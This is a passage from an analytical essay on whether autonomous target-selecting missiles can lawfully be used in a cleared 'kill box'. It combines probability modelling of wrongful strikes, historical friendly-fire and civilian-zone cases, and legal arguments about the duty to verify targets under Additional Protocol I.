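| Assumption | Wrongful strike if clearing fails | Wrongful strike per mission | At least one in 100 missions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 56% | 1.1% | 67% |
| Clearing fails in 1% of missions | 56% | 0.56% | 43% |
| Clearing fails in 0.2% of missions | 56% | 0.11% | 11% |
| 10 vehicles remain | 34% | 0.67% | 49% |
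| 1 vehicle remains | 4% | 0.08% | 8% |
| Missile examines 40% of vehicles | 33% | 0.66% | 49% |
| Missile wrongly accepts 2.5% | 33% | 0.66% | 49% |
| Missile wrongly accepts 1% | 15% | 0.30% | 26% |
| Missile wrongly accepts 10% | 81% | 1.6% | 81% |

If the staff halve the rate at which clearing fails, the risk per mission also halves. Halving the missile's error rate reduces the risk by only about 40%, because the missile can still err on any of the 20 vehicles in the box. This supports the argument that an empty area is enough, since careful clearing is very effective at reducing wrongful strikes. If clearing fails in only one mission in 500, a force could probably fly 100 missions without hitting a civilian vehicle.

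But the first column stays at 56% however rarely clearing fails, because clearing reduces how often the missile encounters civilian vehicles without making it better at recognising them. A force that improves its patrols and drone coverage can truthfully report that its strikes have become safer, but the people in a convoy that the patrols miss are in as much danger as before.

The chance of a wrongful strike also depends on what staff overlook when they clear the area. It is 4% if they miss one shepherd's truck and more than 50% if they miss a convoy. A single figure for how often clearing fails would not show this difference.

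The failure rate would also be hard to measure. Suppose a force has cleared 100 areas and knows of no failures. If the true failure rate were 3%, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none, so the force cannot confidently rule out rates below about 3%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.2%, it would need about 1,500 missions without a failure. It would also have to discover any failures, which is difficult if nobody inspects the wreck.

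The most doubtful assumption is that the errors are independent. If all 20 vehicles are buses of the same model, a missile that accepts one as a target would probably accept the others. In the extreme case, it accepts either every bus of that model or none, with a 5% chance of accepting them all, so the chance of a wrongful strike after a failed clearance drops from 56% to about 5%. But if the missile does accept that model, and the model is common in the region, it will make the same mistake in nearly every failed clearance until somebody notices. A low average error rate on a test range does not rule this out if the test did not include the local buses.

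### What models of search munitions add

Engineers who design weapons that search a wide area have a related problem, because a missile that attacks a rock or a wreck can no longer attack a tank. Operations researchers therefore calculate how false targets affect a search. They often model the false targets as scattered over the ground at random, with a fixed average number per square kilometre.

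If this density is *d*, and *q* is the chance that the missile examines and accepts any one false target, each square kilometre contains on average *dq* false targets that the missile would attack. The chance that it searches an area *A* without attacking any of them is e^(−*dqA*), where e is about 2.718. In the desert case, 20 vehicles in 100 square kilometres give a density of 0.2, and *q* is 0.04 as before. So *dqA* is 0.2 × 0.04 × 100 = 0.8, and the chance of a wrongful strike is 1 − e^(−0.8), about 55%. This is almost the same as the earlier result, which assumed exactly 20 vehicles instead of 20 on average.

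Density and area have the same effect in the formula. Doubling the box's area, with the same traffic per square kilometre, raises the chance to about 80%, and so does doubling the traffic in the original box. A commander who enlarges the search area therefore needs to clear it more thoroughly to keep the risk the same.

The model can also include a tank. If there is one tank at a random place in the box, the missile may find it before it wrongly accepts anything else. Let *r* be the chance that the missile examines and recognises the tank. Averaged over all the places where the tank could be, the chance of hitting it is:

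*r* × (1 − e^(−*dqA*)) / (*dqA*)

Suppose the missile examines the tank with a probability of 0.8 and, when it does, recognises it 90% of the time, so that *r* is 0.72. In a box with no civilian vehicles, it hits the tank 72% of the time. With an average of 20 civilian vehicles, it hits the tank about 50% of the time, a civilian vehicle about 38% of the time, and nothing in about one search out of eight. The risk to civilians is lower than the 55% in a box without a tank, because a missile that has hit the tank cannot hit anything else. An outdated report that a tank is in the box is therefore dangerous even if the staff estimate the civilian traffic correctly, since the missile will keep searching after the tank has left.

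Engineers can reduce wrongful strikes by requiring a closer match to the target profile, but the missile will also reject more real tanks. Suppose a strict setting cuts wrongful acceptances from 5% to 1% and recognition of tanks from 90% to 60%. In the box with civilian traffic, the missile now hits a civilian vehicle about 11% of the time instead of 38%, and still hits the tank about 44% of the time. Most people would choose the strict setting there. In an empty box, the strict setting only lowers the chance of hitting the tank, from 72% to 48%.

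A commander who trusts the clearing will therefore prefer the loose setting. Over 1,000 missions, each with one tank in the box and a 2% chance that clearing has failed, the loose setting would destroy about 240 more tanks than the strict one and hit about five more civilian vehicles. Schmitt and Thurnher accept in principle that users may adjust how much doubt a weapon tolerates to suit the circumstances, allowing more where enemy forces have been very active. That may be reasonable if the information about the area is good. But the commander is then relaxing the missile's own check because of a belief that the box contains no civilians, and civilians need that check only when the belief is wrong.

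## When the area is not empty: people who stay, people who enter and friendly forces

In December 1988, a US Navy jet fired a practice missile with no explosive in it at a hulk on a test range off Hawaii. The Navy had closed several thousand square miles of ocean to merchant ships by issuing a notice to mariners, but an Indian freighter, the Jagvivek, was in the area. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Missile Kills Merchant Ship’s Crewman*, the missile's guidance system locked onto the freighter instead of the hulk, and the impact killed a crewman.

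The desert case could go wrong in much the same way. People had chosen the hulk, but they relied on procedure to keep other ships away, and once a ship was inside the area the missile could home in on it instead. In the Los Angeles Times' *Freighter in Restricted Waters When Hit by Missile, Navy Says* (1988), the Navy said the ship was in restricted waters and had "diverted" the missile. The captain said he was on a course the Navy had given him and had been told 40 minutes before the impact that the ship was out of the danger area. If so, someone was wrong about the ship's position or the boundary. At 15 knots a freighter covers ten nautical miles in 40 minutes, so even a correct position would have been badly out of date when the missile arrived.

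Staff who clear an area on land can make the same mistakes. Their information may be old, people may be unable or unwilling to leave, someone may enter afterwards, and a driver and a headquarters may have different ideas of where the boundary is. Once the area has a name and a line around it, soldiers may make the worse error of assuming that anyone inside must be hostile because no civilian should be there.

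### People who stay and people who come back

In the Vietnam War, US and South Vietnamese forces marked out free-fire zones, which the US command later renamed "specified strike zones". South Vietnamese officials had to approve each zone, but troops could then shell or bomb it without asking for clearance each time, on the assumption that friendly civilians had left and anyone still there belonged to the enemy. People chose the targets, but often without seeing them, because gunners fired many shells at map coordinates where somebody thought the enemy might be.

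In January 1967, during Operation Cedar Falls, US troops moved about 6,000 people out of the Iron Triangle, an area north of Saigon, and razed the village of Ben Suc. The clearance was unusually thorough, but Bernard Rogers, a US general who took part, later recalled flying over the area two days after the operation ended and seeing many people on bicycles and on foot who appeared to be Viet Cong, the communist guerrillas. Many of them probably were, but from a helicopter, a guerrilla without a uniform looks like a farmer going back for rice. Believing that the farmers had gone made it easier to mistake any who returned for guerrillas.

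People stay in such places, or return to them, because they have crops to harvest, animals to feed or a parent who cannot walk. The camp that the army has prepared for them may also be miserable, and some people never see the leaflet telling them to leave. An army can reduce the number who remain or return by providing transport, time and somewhere decent to go, but it is unlikely to reduce it to zero.

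The desert missile searches for only 20 minutes, whereas free-fire zones stayed in force for months or years, so a family is much less likely to come home during the search. This advantage depends on the staff confirming that the area is empty just before launch. If troops clear an area in January and a commander relies on that in March, the short search does little to protect people who came back in February.

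### From "nobody should be here" to "whoever is here is hostile"

The Atlantic Council's *The Netzarim Corridor* reports that from November 2023 the Israeli army controlled a strip of land that cut northern Gaza off from the rest of the territory. The strip grew to 47 square kilometres, about half the area of the desert case. In The Times of Israel's *In Gaza’s Netzarim Corridor, IDF establishes temporary bases for an indefinite stay*, a deputy brigade commander said that such zones are meant to give soldiers enough ground around them to have time to respond to an attack.

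In December 2024, soldiers told Haaretz that troops shot anyone who crossed a line north of the corridor. The line was on no map and in no official order, according to Kubovich (2024) in *‘No Civilians–Everyone’s a Terrorist’*. A battalion commander had told the soldiers that anyone crossing was a terrorist, with "no exceptions, no civilians", according to *Israel media report accuses troops of indiscriminate killing of Gaza civilians*. An officer recalled a commander announcing that 200 militants had died when only 10 of the dead were known members of Hamas. People chose these targets, but if the soldiers are right, their orders left them to check only whether somebody had crossed the line.

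A reservist who had served in the corridor gave Sky News a similar account in July 2025. Commanders reasoned that people knew they should not be there, and "if he still comes, it means he's a terrorist" (quoted in Consortium News, *Another IDF Soldier in Gaza Speaks Out*, 2025). The reservist did not believe this and thought those who came were mostly poor civilians with few choices. Common Dreams adds that the troops were living in the homes of displaced Palestinians at the edge of a civilian neighbourhood. Some of the people walking towards them may have been trying to go home.

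The army rejected the accusation. It told Haaretz that the highest levels of command approve all operations in the corridor, that attacks follow "mandatory procedures", and that they are directed "at military targets only", according to the reply reproduced in NationofChange's *Israeli soldiers enforce kill zone in Gaza, targeting civilians* (2024). The accusation rests on anonymous testimony in a newspaper, not a court's finding, and outsiders have little means of checking each shooting. But the army's reply does not settle whether the people targeted were fighters, because commanders who counted everyone beyond the line as a fighter could sincerely report that every attack had a military target.

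Presence in a forbidden area is weak evidence of hostility even when a warning works very well. Suppose 1,000 civilians and two fighters would normally cross an area in a day, and a warning keeps away 99% of the civilians but neither fighter. Ten civilians and two fighters then enter, so five out of six people in the area are civilians. The same thing can happen wherever civilians greatly outnumber fighters. Fighters also try harder to stay hidden, so civilians probably make up an even larger share of the people soldiers see.

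Such a rule also makes its errors hard to find. If everyone who dies beyond the line is recorded as a terrorist, the records will show no civilian deaths there, and the next commander will seem to have stronger grounds for keeping the rule.

The desert missile is less prone to this mistake because it also checks the vehicle against a target profile, and civilians do not drive tanks. The broader the profile, the less this check helps. A missile that accepted any moving vehicle in a forbidden area would apply the rule the soldiers described, but with no soldier who might doubt it.

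In Ukraine, cheap drones have created zones that nobody cleared. By 2025, small drones patrolled a belt many kilometres deep along the front, which soldiers called the kill zone because drone crews could attack almost anything that moved there. Russian Telegram channels declared a "red zone" in and around the city of Kherson, where many civilians still lived, and announced that any vehicle inside it was a target. A UN commission of inquiry concluded in May 2025 that Russian drone crews had deliberately killed civilians there and that the killings were crimes against humanity.

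People chose these targets too. The crews steered by live video and could see whom they were attacking, which is partly why the commission could infer that the attacks were intentional. Some drones in the war used software to stay locked on a target if jamming cut the video link in the last seconds, but a person had normally picked the target first. Having a person watch is therefore not enough, because a drone operator who has accepted that everyone in the red zone is a legitimate target will see nothing in the video that could lead them to stop the attack.

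### What a warning changes in law

Under Additional Protocol I, attackers must give effective advance warning of an attack that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it. The warning does not replace the other precautions. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. Somebody who stays at home after reading a leaflet, or drives down a closed road, is not taking part in hostilities. If in doubt about whether a person is a civilian, the attacker must presume that they are.

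If a warning could cancel civilians' protection, an army could make any inhabited place a lawful target by dropping leaflets on it, and most of those who died would be the people least able to leave. Some lawyers make an exception for civilians who deliberately stay to shield a military target, arguing that they are taking part in the fighting. That exception depends on why a particular person stayed, which cannot be determined from a map.

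A warning can still change what an attacker may lawfully do if it gets people to leave. If most of the inhabitants go, the attacker can expect less civilian harm, and an attack that would have been disproportionate before may now be proportionate. But the attacker has to base that estimate on how many people actually left, which may be far fewer than the number who received the warning.

Dragomir Milošević commanded the Bosnian Serb corps that besieged Sarajevo in 1994 and 1995. In his case before the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, the defence argued that whole parts of the city were military areas because there were soldiers and front lines in and around them. The judges refused to decide the case by zone and instead examined who and what the corps had attacked in particular incidents. In 2009 the appeals chamber stressed that the ban on targeting civilians is absolute. Labelling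 a whole district as military would have covered both a mortar crew, which the law allows forces to attack, and the passengers on a passing tram, whom it protects.

The same problem had come up at sea in the Second World War, when Germany declared operational zones and sank neutral merchant ships in them without warning. In 1946 the Nuremberg tribunal found that Admiral Karl Dönitz had broken the law on submarine warfare by ordering this. It did not base his sentence on those breaches, partly because Britain and the United States had fought in similar ways.

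A city under siege contains far more civilians than a stretch of desert, so a commander has much better reason to think that a vehicle in a desert kill box is military. Declaring a box closed strengthens that reason only if people know about the closure and can obey it.

### Friendly aircraft that computers took for missiles

Friendly forces ought to be much easier to keep out of the way than civilians. CNA found that US forces reduced attacks on their own side sooner than they reduced civilian casualties, partly because friendly units can share their locations. Friendly units can also carry equipment that identifies them. A civilian scrap dealer in a gully can do neither. If procedures sometimes fail even for friendly units, we should expect them to fail for civilians too.

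On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a company of US Marines fought its way across a bridge in the city of Nasiriyah. A second company, which did not know where the first had gone, called for air support. The pilots of the A-10 attack aircraft were told that there were no friendly forces north of the bridge, and they attacked what they took to be pickup trucks at least eight times. When the Marines tried to retreat, the second company told the pilots not to let them back across. The attack lasted about 20 minutes and killed at least 10 Marines. The pilots chose which vehicles to attack, but they believed the vehicles were the enemy's because they had been wrongly told that the area held no friendly forces.

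In the same war, the US Patriot air-defence system shot down two allied aircraft after its computer misclassified each as an enemy missile.

The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait late on 22 March. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and showed it coming straight at the battery. The target profile for such missiles covered the many models available worldwide instead of those Iraq was likely to have, and it was so broad that a jet descending to land fitted it. The battery's coded radio query, known as IFF (identification friend or foe), got no answer. The crew had about a minute to decide. They followed their rules of engagement and fired, killing both airmen.

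Several safeguards had failed beforehand:

- The Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, probably in its power supply, and nothing in the cockpit showed this. There was a procedure for flying without IFF, but the aircrew could not use it because they did not know they needed it.
- The battery could also have used a simpler, unencrypted IFF code that all coalition aircraft carried, but it had not loaded the codes.
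- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and lacked the wider picture of the airspace.
- The people who wrote the return procedures had not taken into account where the Patriot batteries were.

On 2 April, another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over central Iraq and killed the pilot. For this case, CNA found that planners had set up no corridors for returning aircraft. The computer misclassified the jet as a ballistic missile that would land in the area the unit was defending. An early-warning aircraft was tracking the same jet and had reported it as friendly, but the Patriot system listed it as unknown and did not connect the two tracks. The operator switched the launchers to operating mode without examining the track, and a few seconds later the system fired automatically.

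The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, concluded that encrypted IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises before the war. It also criticised Patriot's largely automatic operation, in which crews had learned to trust the software. This made sense for an attack by many missiles at once, but in Iraq the crews met nine ballistic missiles in 30 days, among about 41,000 coalition flights. The 60 deployed Patriot units may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a tiny error rate was likely to kill somebody. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skills needed to track aircraft.

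Patriot engaged all nine missiles, and none caused damage or deaths, so people might have died if the system had been slower to fire. The board wanted both kinds of safeguard. Aircraft would have safe return corridors, which are a matter of procedure, and operators would have more oversight and control of what a battery does.

### "All aircraft recovered"

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at US Navy F/A-18s that were returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The Houthis, an armed group in Yemen, had been attacking the ships with drones and cruise missiles that night. The first missile destroyed a jet after its two crew members had ejected. The second passed one or two plane lengths behind another jet and fell into the sea. People decided to fire, but much of their information came from faulty equipment.

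According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), people on the cruiser believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed. This belief is similar to "there are no friendly tanks in the box", and it had the same effect. The two jets appeared as "unknown", and if every friendly aircraft has landed, an unknown aircraft flying towards the ships is probably an enemy. The cruiser's crew mistook the first jet for a cruise missile.

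The systems that could have corrected the belief were also failing. The data link that shows ships and aircraft each other's positions had been down for about three hours earlier that night. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the IFF equipment was also not working and that the sailors on watch did not know. The Navy later found the same kind of fault across the fleet. The cruiser had reduced its radar coverage to let a helicopter land, and the early-warning aircraft overhead was having radar trouble. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier's group and had not helped plan that day's mission.

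U.S. Fleet Forces Command's official summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the misidentification to too little joint training, a lack of cohesion in the group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning that crew members did not challenge a doubtful decision firmly enough. Investigators also judged the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’*. Being able to call off an attack helps only if somebody realises in time that they should. In this case, somebody said "Stop shooting at us" over the radio, but the officer overseeing the battle did not intervene until almost five minutes after the first report of firing.

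More cases occurred in 2026, during the US war with Iran. In March, three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributes the losses to Kuwaiti air defences, and people familiar with the matter told Air & Space Forces Magazine that at least one Kuwaiti fighter was probably responsible (*Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*). If that is right, a pilot fired, not an automatic battery on the ground. On 4 December, an American F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz. CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* (2026) reports a preliminary finding of "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft". All the aircrew in both incidents survived. Abraham (2026), in *Iran war*, notes that the full findings on the F-16 are still to come, so it is too early to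 know which safeguards failed.

### Whether better procedure would have been enough

A defender of the desert missile can reply that poor procedure caused these failures, and that the argument for an empty area assumes good procedure. This reply is fair for most of the attacks on friendly forces, because investigators could name particular steps, most of them easy, that would probably have prevented the deaths. It is weaker for the civilian zones, as the table shows.

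| Case | Who or what chose the target | What would probably have prevented the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Free-fire zones, Vietnam | People, often firing at places they could not see | Procedure for those willing to leave; a look for those who stayed or came back |
| Jagvivek, 1988 | A crew chose the hulk, and the missile's seeker locked onto the freighter | Procedure: a search of the range just before launch |
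| Tornado, 2003 | A computer classified the aircraft, and a crew fired | Procedure: loaded codes, a route away from the batteries, a narrower target profile |
| Nasiriyah, 2003 | Pilots | Procedure: an accurate report of where the first company was |
| F/A-18, 2003 | A computer classified the aircraft and fired after an operator enabled it | Either: a return corridor, or an operator who examined the track |
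| Netzarim, 2024 (soldiers' account) | Soldiers | A look at each person, under orders that allowed for civilians |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | The ship's crew | Procedure: working IFF and a correct count of the aircraft still in the air |
| Kherson, 2024–25 | Drone crews watching live video | Neither, as long as the crews meant to attack civilians |

Nobody could have known who would cross the line at Netzarim on a given day, or which farmer would cycle back into the Iron Triangle, until the person appeared. With friendly aircraft, somebody did know most of the important facts before the attack, but the information did not reach the person who fired.

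The reply has a weakness even in the cases that best support it. An investigator can nearly always find the missing step afterwards, but a commander needs to know before the launch whether the procedure is working. The Tornado's crew thought their IFF was on, and the sailors on the Gettysburg thought theirs was working. Both were following procedures that had already failed, without any warning. The British inquiry led to a recommendation that every aircraft should check its IFF with a controller after take-off. That would probably have exposed the Tornado's fault if it was already there, but a fault that developed later in the flight would still have gone unnoticed.

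Adding safeguards helps less than it seems to if one cause can disable several of them. Without the missing communications equipment, the Patriot crew couldn't see the wider air picture, and they may also have had more trouble receiving the IFF codes. Similarly, if the drone footage, patrol reports and positions of friendly tanks in the desert all reach the staff through one network, an outage could leave the staff with three outdated sources that appear to agree that the box is empty.

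This is why looking at the object is valuable, even if people often misjudge what they see. It can catch an error even when nobody knows which procedure failed. The British inquiry found that if the Patriot crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Watching the aircraft a little longer could have saved it despite the silent IFF, the missing codes and the badly planned route.

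These cases can't be used to estimate a failure rate for strikes in the desert. Patriot crews and the Gettysburg were defending themselves or others in crowded airspace, where waiting another minute might have been fatal. The desert commander is attacking at a time of their own choosing, in a place with hardly any traffic, so it is easier to clear the area properly and there is more time to look at the vehicle before striking it.

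## Whether the law requires someone to verify the particular target

The law may not oblige anyone to look at the vehicle, even if a commander has time to do so. Article 57(2)(a)(i) of Additional Protocol I requires those who plan or decide upon an attack to "do everything feasible ..." are military objectives and that no other rule of the Protocol protects them. The dispute is over whether anyone can have met this requirement at launch, before the missile has found a vehicle.

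### What verification involves

Sari divides the duty to verify into four parts. Suppose a drone has filmed a tank under some trees and a commander wants an aircraft to bomb it. The staff gather information, such as the film and reports of enemy units nearby. They assess how reliable it is, since the film may be three hours old and the tank may be an inflatable decoy. They classify the object in law, concluding that an enemy tank is a military objective. Finally, somebody must confirm that the object about to be struck is the one the staff classified, a step Sari calls individuation. If the tank has driven away and a farmer has parked a tractor under the trees, the bomb will kill the farmer even if the staff did the first three steps perfectly.

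The treaty spells out only the legal classification. Sari infers the rest from the word "verify", earlier drafts and military manuals. A 1958 draft, for example, required attackers to make sure that a target was a military objective and that they had "duly identified" it.

At the conference where states negotiated the Protocol, Switzerland and Austria argued that only senior commanders could realistically carry out such duties. Most states now take a broader view. The British manual applies the duty to anyone with discretion over how to carry out an attack, including a single soldier who opens fire on their own initiative.

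The duty to verify also continues after a commander approves a target. The British manual gives the example of an enemy headquarters that stops being a military objective once the unit moves elsewhere. Under the Norwegian manual, soldiers who lose sight of the person they intend to attack must identify that person again.

### How much checking, and how much certainty

An early draft offered negotiators a choice between a duty to "ensure" that targets were military and a duty to take reasonable steps. Britain objected that the first was unrealistically absolute, and the conference settled on "everything feasible". States generally understand this to mean whatever is practically possible in the circumstances, considering both humanitarian and military needs. A commander may take into account the danger to a patrol sent to look at a target, or another unit's urgent need for the only drone. A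 commander who did everything feasible and still hit a bus has not breached the duty.

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues, as Boothby does, that being unable to contact the desert missile after launch does not excuse omitting a precaution that another weapon would have made feasible. If it did, an army could escape much of the duty to take precautions by buying missiles it cannot contact after launch.

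There is no agreed level of certainty that the checking must produce. Sari collects these standards:

| Source | How sure an attacker must be |
|---|---|
| ICRC's commentary on the Protocol | Even slight doubt obliges the attacker to seek more information |
| France and Spain | Reasonably certain |
| Norway | More likely than not that the target is lawful |
| United Kingdom | The target gets the benefit of the doubt only if the doubt is "substantial" |
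| United States | An honest belief in good faith, based on more than "mere speculation" |

Many lawyers reject the first standard because intelligence in war is rarely complete. Sari thinks it is a mistake to look for one fixed threshold, and that the certainty required should depend on the military advantage and the harm a misidentification would cause.

How certain a commander can be that the desert missile has chosen a tank depends on how likely the box is to contain one, as well as on the quality of the match. In the invented example used earlier, clearing fails in 2% of missions and then leaves an average of 20 civilian vehicles in the box. If every box also contains one tank, about one strike in 100 hits a civilian vehicle. If only one box in ten contains a tank, the figure rises to about one in eight, even though the missile and the clearing work just as well. A commander who has no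 particular reason to expect tanks in the box therefore has much less reason to trust a match. A seven-in-eight chance that the target is a tank would satisfy Norway's standard but probably not France's.

### Why the duty outlasts activation

Sari's main argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The duty applies to the specific object that the weapon will strike, not to the category it belongs to.
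2. When the commander activates an autonomous weapon, nobody has yet determined which object that will be.
3. The commander therefore cannot complete the duty at activation.

The second premise follows from the definition of an autonomous weapon. If people have already picked out the tank or the convoy, the weapon is not selecting the target.

The first premise needs more support. Sari notes that the treaty refers to "the objectives to be attacked", and that someone can know rocket launchers are military objectives without knowing whether the object on a screen is a launcher or a lorry. When the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia tried Pavle Strugar over the shelling of Dubrovnik's Old Town, the judges did not accept a bare assertion that enemy forces might have been inside the walls. They looked for credible intelligence about specific targets and found none. The US military's manual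 on the law of war also requires attackers to confirm that the object is the intended target.

This is good evidence that a label on an area or a category cannot replace information about what the weapon will hit. It is weaker evidence that people must always get that information for each object separately, because the judges were not considering a weapon that finds its target after launch.

If Sari is right, people and the missile share the four parts of the duty in the desert case. Lawyers complete the legal classification before launch. The missile gathers some of the information and helps assess its reliability, and only the missile can confirm that this vehicle is one of the things the lawyers had in mind.

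Sari does not conclude that the launch is unlawful, but it is lawful only if the law allows a machine to finish the verification and this machine does so well enough. The desert missile is clearly weak on the second condition, because the lawyers approved attacks on enemy tanks and the missile cannot tell an enemy tank from any other.

### Judging every possible strike in advance

The ICRC holds that people must determine whether their attacks are lawful and cannot delegate this to a machine. Since no person intervenes after activation, they must determine this before they activate the weapon. They have to consider every strike that could occur, anywhere in the area and at any time during the search, and allow for changes they could reasonably foresee.

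In the desert, the commander would have to ask what the missile would classify as a tank within the 100 square kilometres during the next 20 minutes, and whether it would be lawful to strike each of those things. These might include a bulldozer, an armoured ambulance, a friendly tank that has taken a wrong turn and a wreck on a trailer. In one of the ICRC's examples, a force activates a weapon against military troop carriers where it could reasonably expect civilian vehicles to trigger a strike. The ICRC considers this an indiscriminate attack. It says the same of activating a weapon without knowing what else could trigger it, so a commander who doesn't know that the missile can mistake bulldozers for tanks may break the law by activating it.

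Nobody could carry out this assessment for a large city over two days. The ICRC therefore wants a treaty to limit the area, duration and kinds of target, and has urged the UN expert group to restrict targets to objects that are military by nature. A tank qualifies, and its status is unlikely to change in 20 minutes. A civilian lorry that the enemy has borrowed to carry troops is a military objective only while it is used that way, and a target profile can hardly capture this temporary use.

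### When the attack begins

The ICRC's timing also depends on what counts as an attack. The Protocol defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary", which could refer to the launch or to the moment the missile dives on the tank. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, treat the timing of legal assessments as an open question. According to Sari, they consider the view that an attack begins when it directly endangers somebody. That could be when the weapon selects an object to strike, when it first identifies a possible target, or when it starts comparing sensor readings with its target profile. If the attack begins instead with the human act that triggers it, activating the weapon is more like laying a mine.

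The ICRC says an attack begins when a commander activates the weapon, and cites a 1996 treaty on mines that applies several rules about attacks from the moment a force lays the mine. It also counts each object that a weapon selects and engages as a separate attack, so a weapon that destroys four tanks carries out four attacks, all of which begin at activation. This partly answers Article 36's fear that a week of strikes could be treated as one attack, because each strike must be lawful on its own. But the commander can still assess all four attacks together.

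Other lawyers think an attack begins later. According to Sari, Diego Mauri argues that it begins when the weapon releases force against a selected target. On that view, the desert missile has not begun an attack after 12 minutes of unsuccessful searching. The duty to verify before attacking still applies, but no one is in a position to perform it. Kwik thinks much of the dispute about whether autonomous weapons are lawful comes from disagreement about what counts as an attack. If every firing were a separate attack requiring a new human assessment, hardly any such weapon could be lawful.

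If the commander can still stop the missile, it matters little whether the attack began at launch or has yet to begin, because the duty to call off an unlawful attack applies either way. The ICRC adds that instructions issued beforehand are not a sufficient precaution by themselves, and that attackers should keep gathering information during the attack where feasible. If a drone shows buses entering the box after 12 minutes, the commander must use any working abort link.

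When the attack legally begins matters much more for a missile that nobody can contact. If it began at activation, the commander may have complied by making a sound assessment then, but if it begins at the strike, compliance depends on whether the missile can lawfully complete that assessment. The ICRC wants users to be able to monitor and deactivate these weapons. Where they cannot, it would require the weapon to destroy or neutralise itself, with a backup that switches it off. A desert missile that destroyed itself after 20 minutes might meet this condition, but the time limit would not protect passengers on a bus that arrived after 12 minutes.

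### Does the ICRC's position rule out every autonomous weapon?

Sari objects that the ICRC cannot consistently reserve all legal assessments to people and also accept some autonomous weapons. Part of the duty to verify targets is to confirm the particular object, which no person can do if the weapon finds the object after activation. So if only people may make legal assessments, no autonomous weapon can be lawful. Yet the ICRC reserves these assessments to people and would prohibit only some autonomous weapons, regulating the rest.

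Sari also doubts that anyone can separate legal assessments from the technical tasks that the ICRC lets machines perform. When a missile compares a heat signature with its target profile and requires a certain level of match, it gathers information and tests whether that information is reliable, which are both parts of the legal duty.

One of two possible replies is that people can verify an object without being able to point to it. If customs officers check every crate in a container and then seal the container, they have checked any crate that is later picked from it at random. Similarly, if the staff know that nothing in the box except enemy tanks could trigger the missile, they know that whatever it strikes will be an enemy tank. This is more than knowing that tanks are military objectives, which is not knowledge about any particular vehicle.

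The reply is sound for a sealed container. But the staff in the desert have not opened every crate, and someone may drive in after launch, so the reply holds only to the extent that the clearance is reliable. Sari points out that verification must continue until the strike, which is a good reason to want another check where the clearance might fail.

The other reply relies on the ICRC's description of the human task, which is to judge both whether the object is a military objective and whether the machine's processes are good enough for the attack to be lawful. The missile's match would then be like a pilot's radar reading, a piece of evidence a person has decided in advance to rely on. Sari likewise thinks the treaty lets commanders choose the instruments they use to carry out the duty.

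On this reading, both positions would let a well-tested missile recognise a tank in the desert, provided that a competent person had decided the recognition was reliable enough for that place. They differ more over the borrowed lorry. The ICRC thinks a person must judge the lorry's status in context, while Sari thinks it depends on how well a machine can do this. Sari's objection is therefore strong against the general claim that machines may not make legal assessments, but weaker against what the ICRC requires of commanders.

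### May a machine finish the job?

Boulanin and colleagues trace the disagreement to two views of the law of war. The first is that the law governs only effects, so a force may combine people and machines as it likes if the results are lawful. The second is that the law also requires people to make certain evaluations themselves. Boulanin and colleagues found that the law gives no general answer.

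Lieblich and Benvenisti (2016), in *The obligation to exercise discretion in warfare*, consider autonomous weapons unlawful, a conclusion that the ICRC avoids. They regard modern war as the use of executive power by states against individuals, so they think basic principles of administrative law should apply, above all the duty to exercise proper discretion. Under that duty, for example, an official who decides on licences may have to consider an unusual application on its merits instead of applying a fixed rule. They think an automated weapon cannot exercise the discretion that the law of war requires.

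If this argument is right, emptying the desert of civilians does not make the missile lawful, because the tank's crew are individuals too. The argument explains why a correct result might not be enough. But it depends on applying a principle of peacetime government to war, where soldiers have long shelled positions without considering each person in them. Most states do not treat every autonomous weapon as unlawful, so the argument is better read as a proposal for interpreting the law than as a description of settled law.

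Lewis, another international lawyer, argues that international law presupposes that humans, not machines, must comply with it. This is a good reason to hold the commander responsible for verification, but it does not by itself settle which parts of that work the commander may leave to a missile.

Several lawyers think the text permits delegation. According to Sari, Tim McFarland finds no explicit requirement that a person, rather than software, carry out any step in targeting. Boothby (2025), in *AI Warfare and the Law*, calls the article "agnostic" about whether a human takes the precautions. Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, argues that the article requires an analysis, which machines may one day perform as well as people or better. Jensen adds that states disagree too widely for anyone to claim that the law already requires human judgement. That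 is fair, but the same disagreement makes it hard to claim that states have agreed to do without human judgement.

Marco Sassòli's version, which Sari also cites, is the most useful for the desert. Sassòli accepts that the rules are addressed to people, but allows those people to be far from the attack in time and place. They must define the parameters of the attack and make sure the machine has the information it needs to apply them. A missile told to "attack enemy tanks" lacks that information, because it cannot sense which army owns a tank. A missile told to "attack anything in this box that matches the profile" has what it needs, but only because the commander has taken responsibility for whose tanks are in the box.

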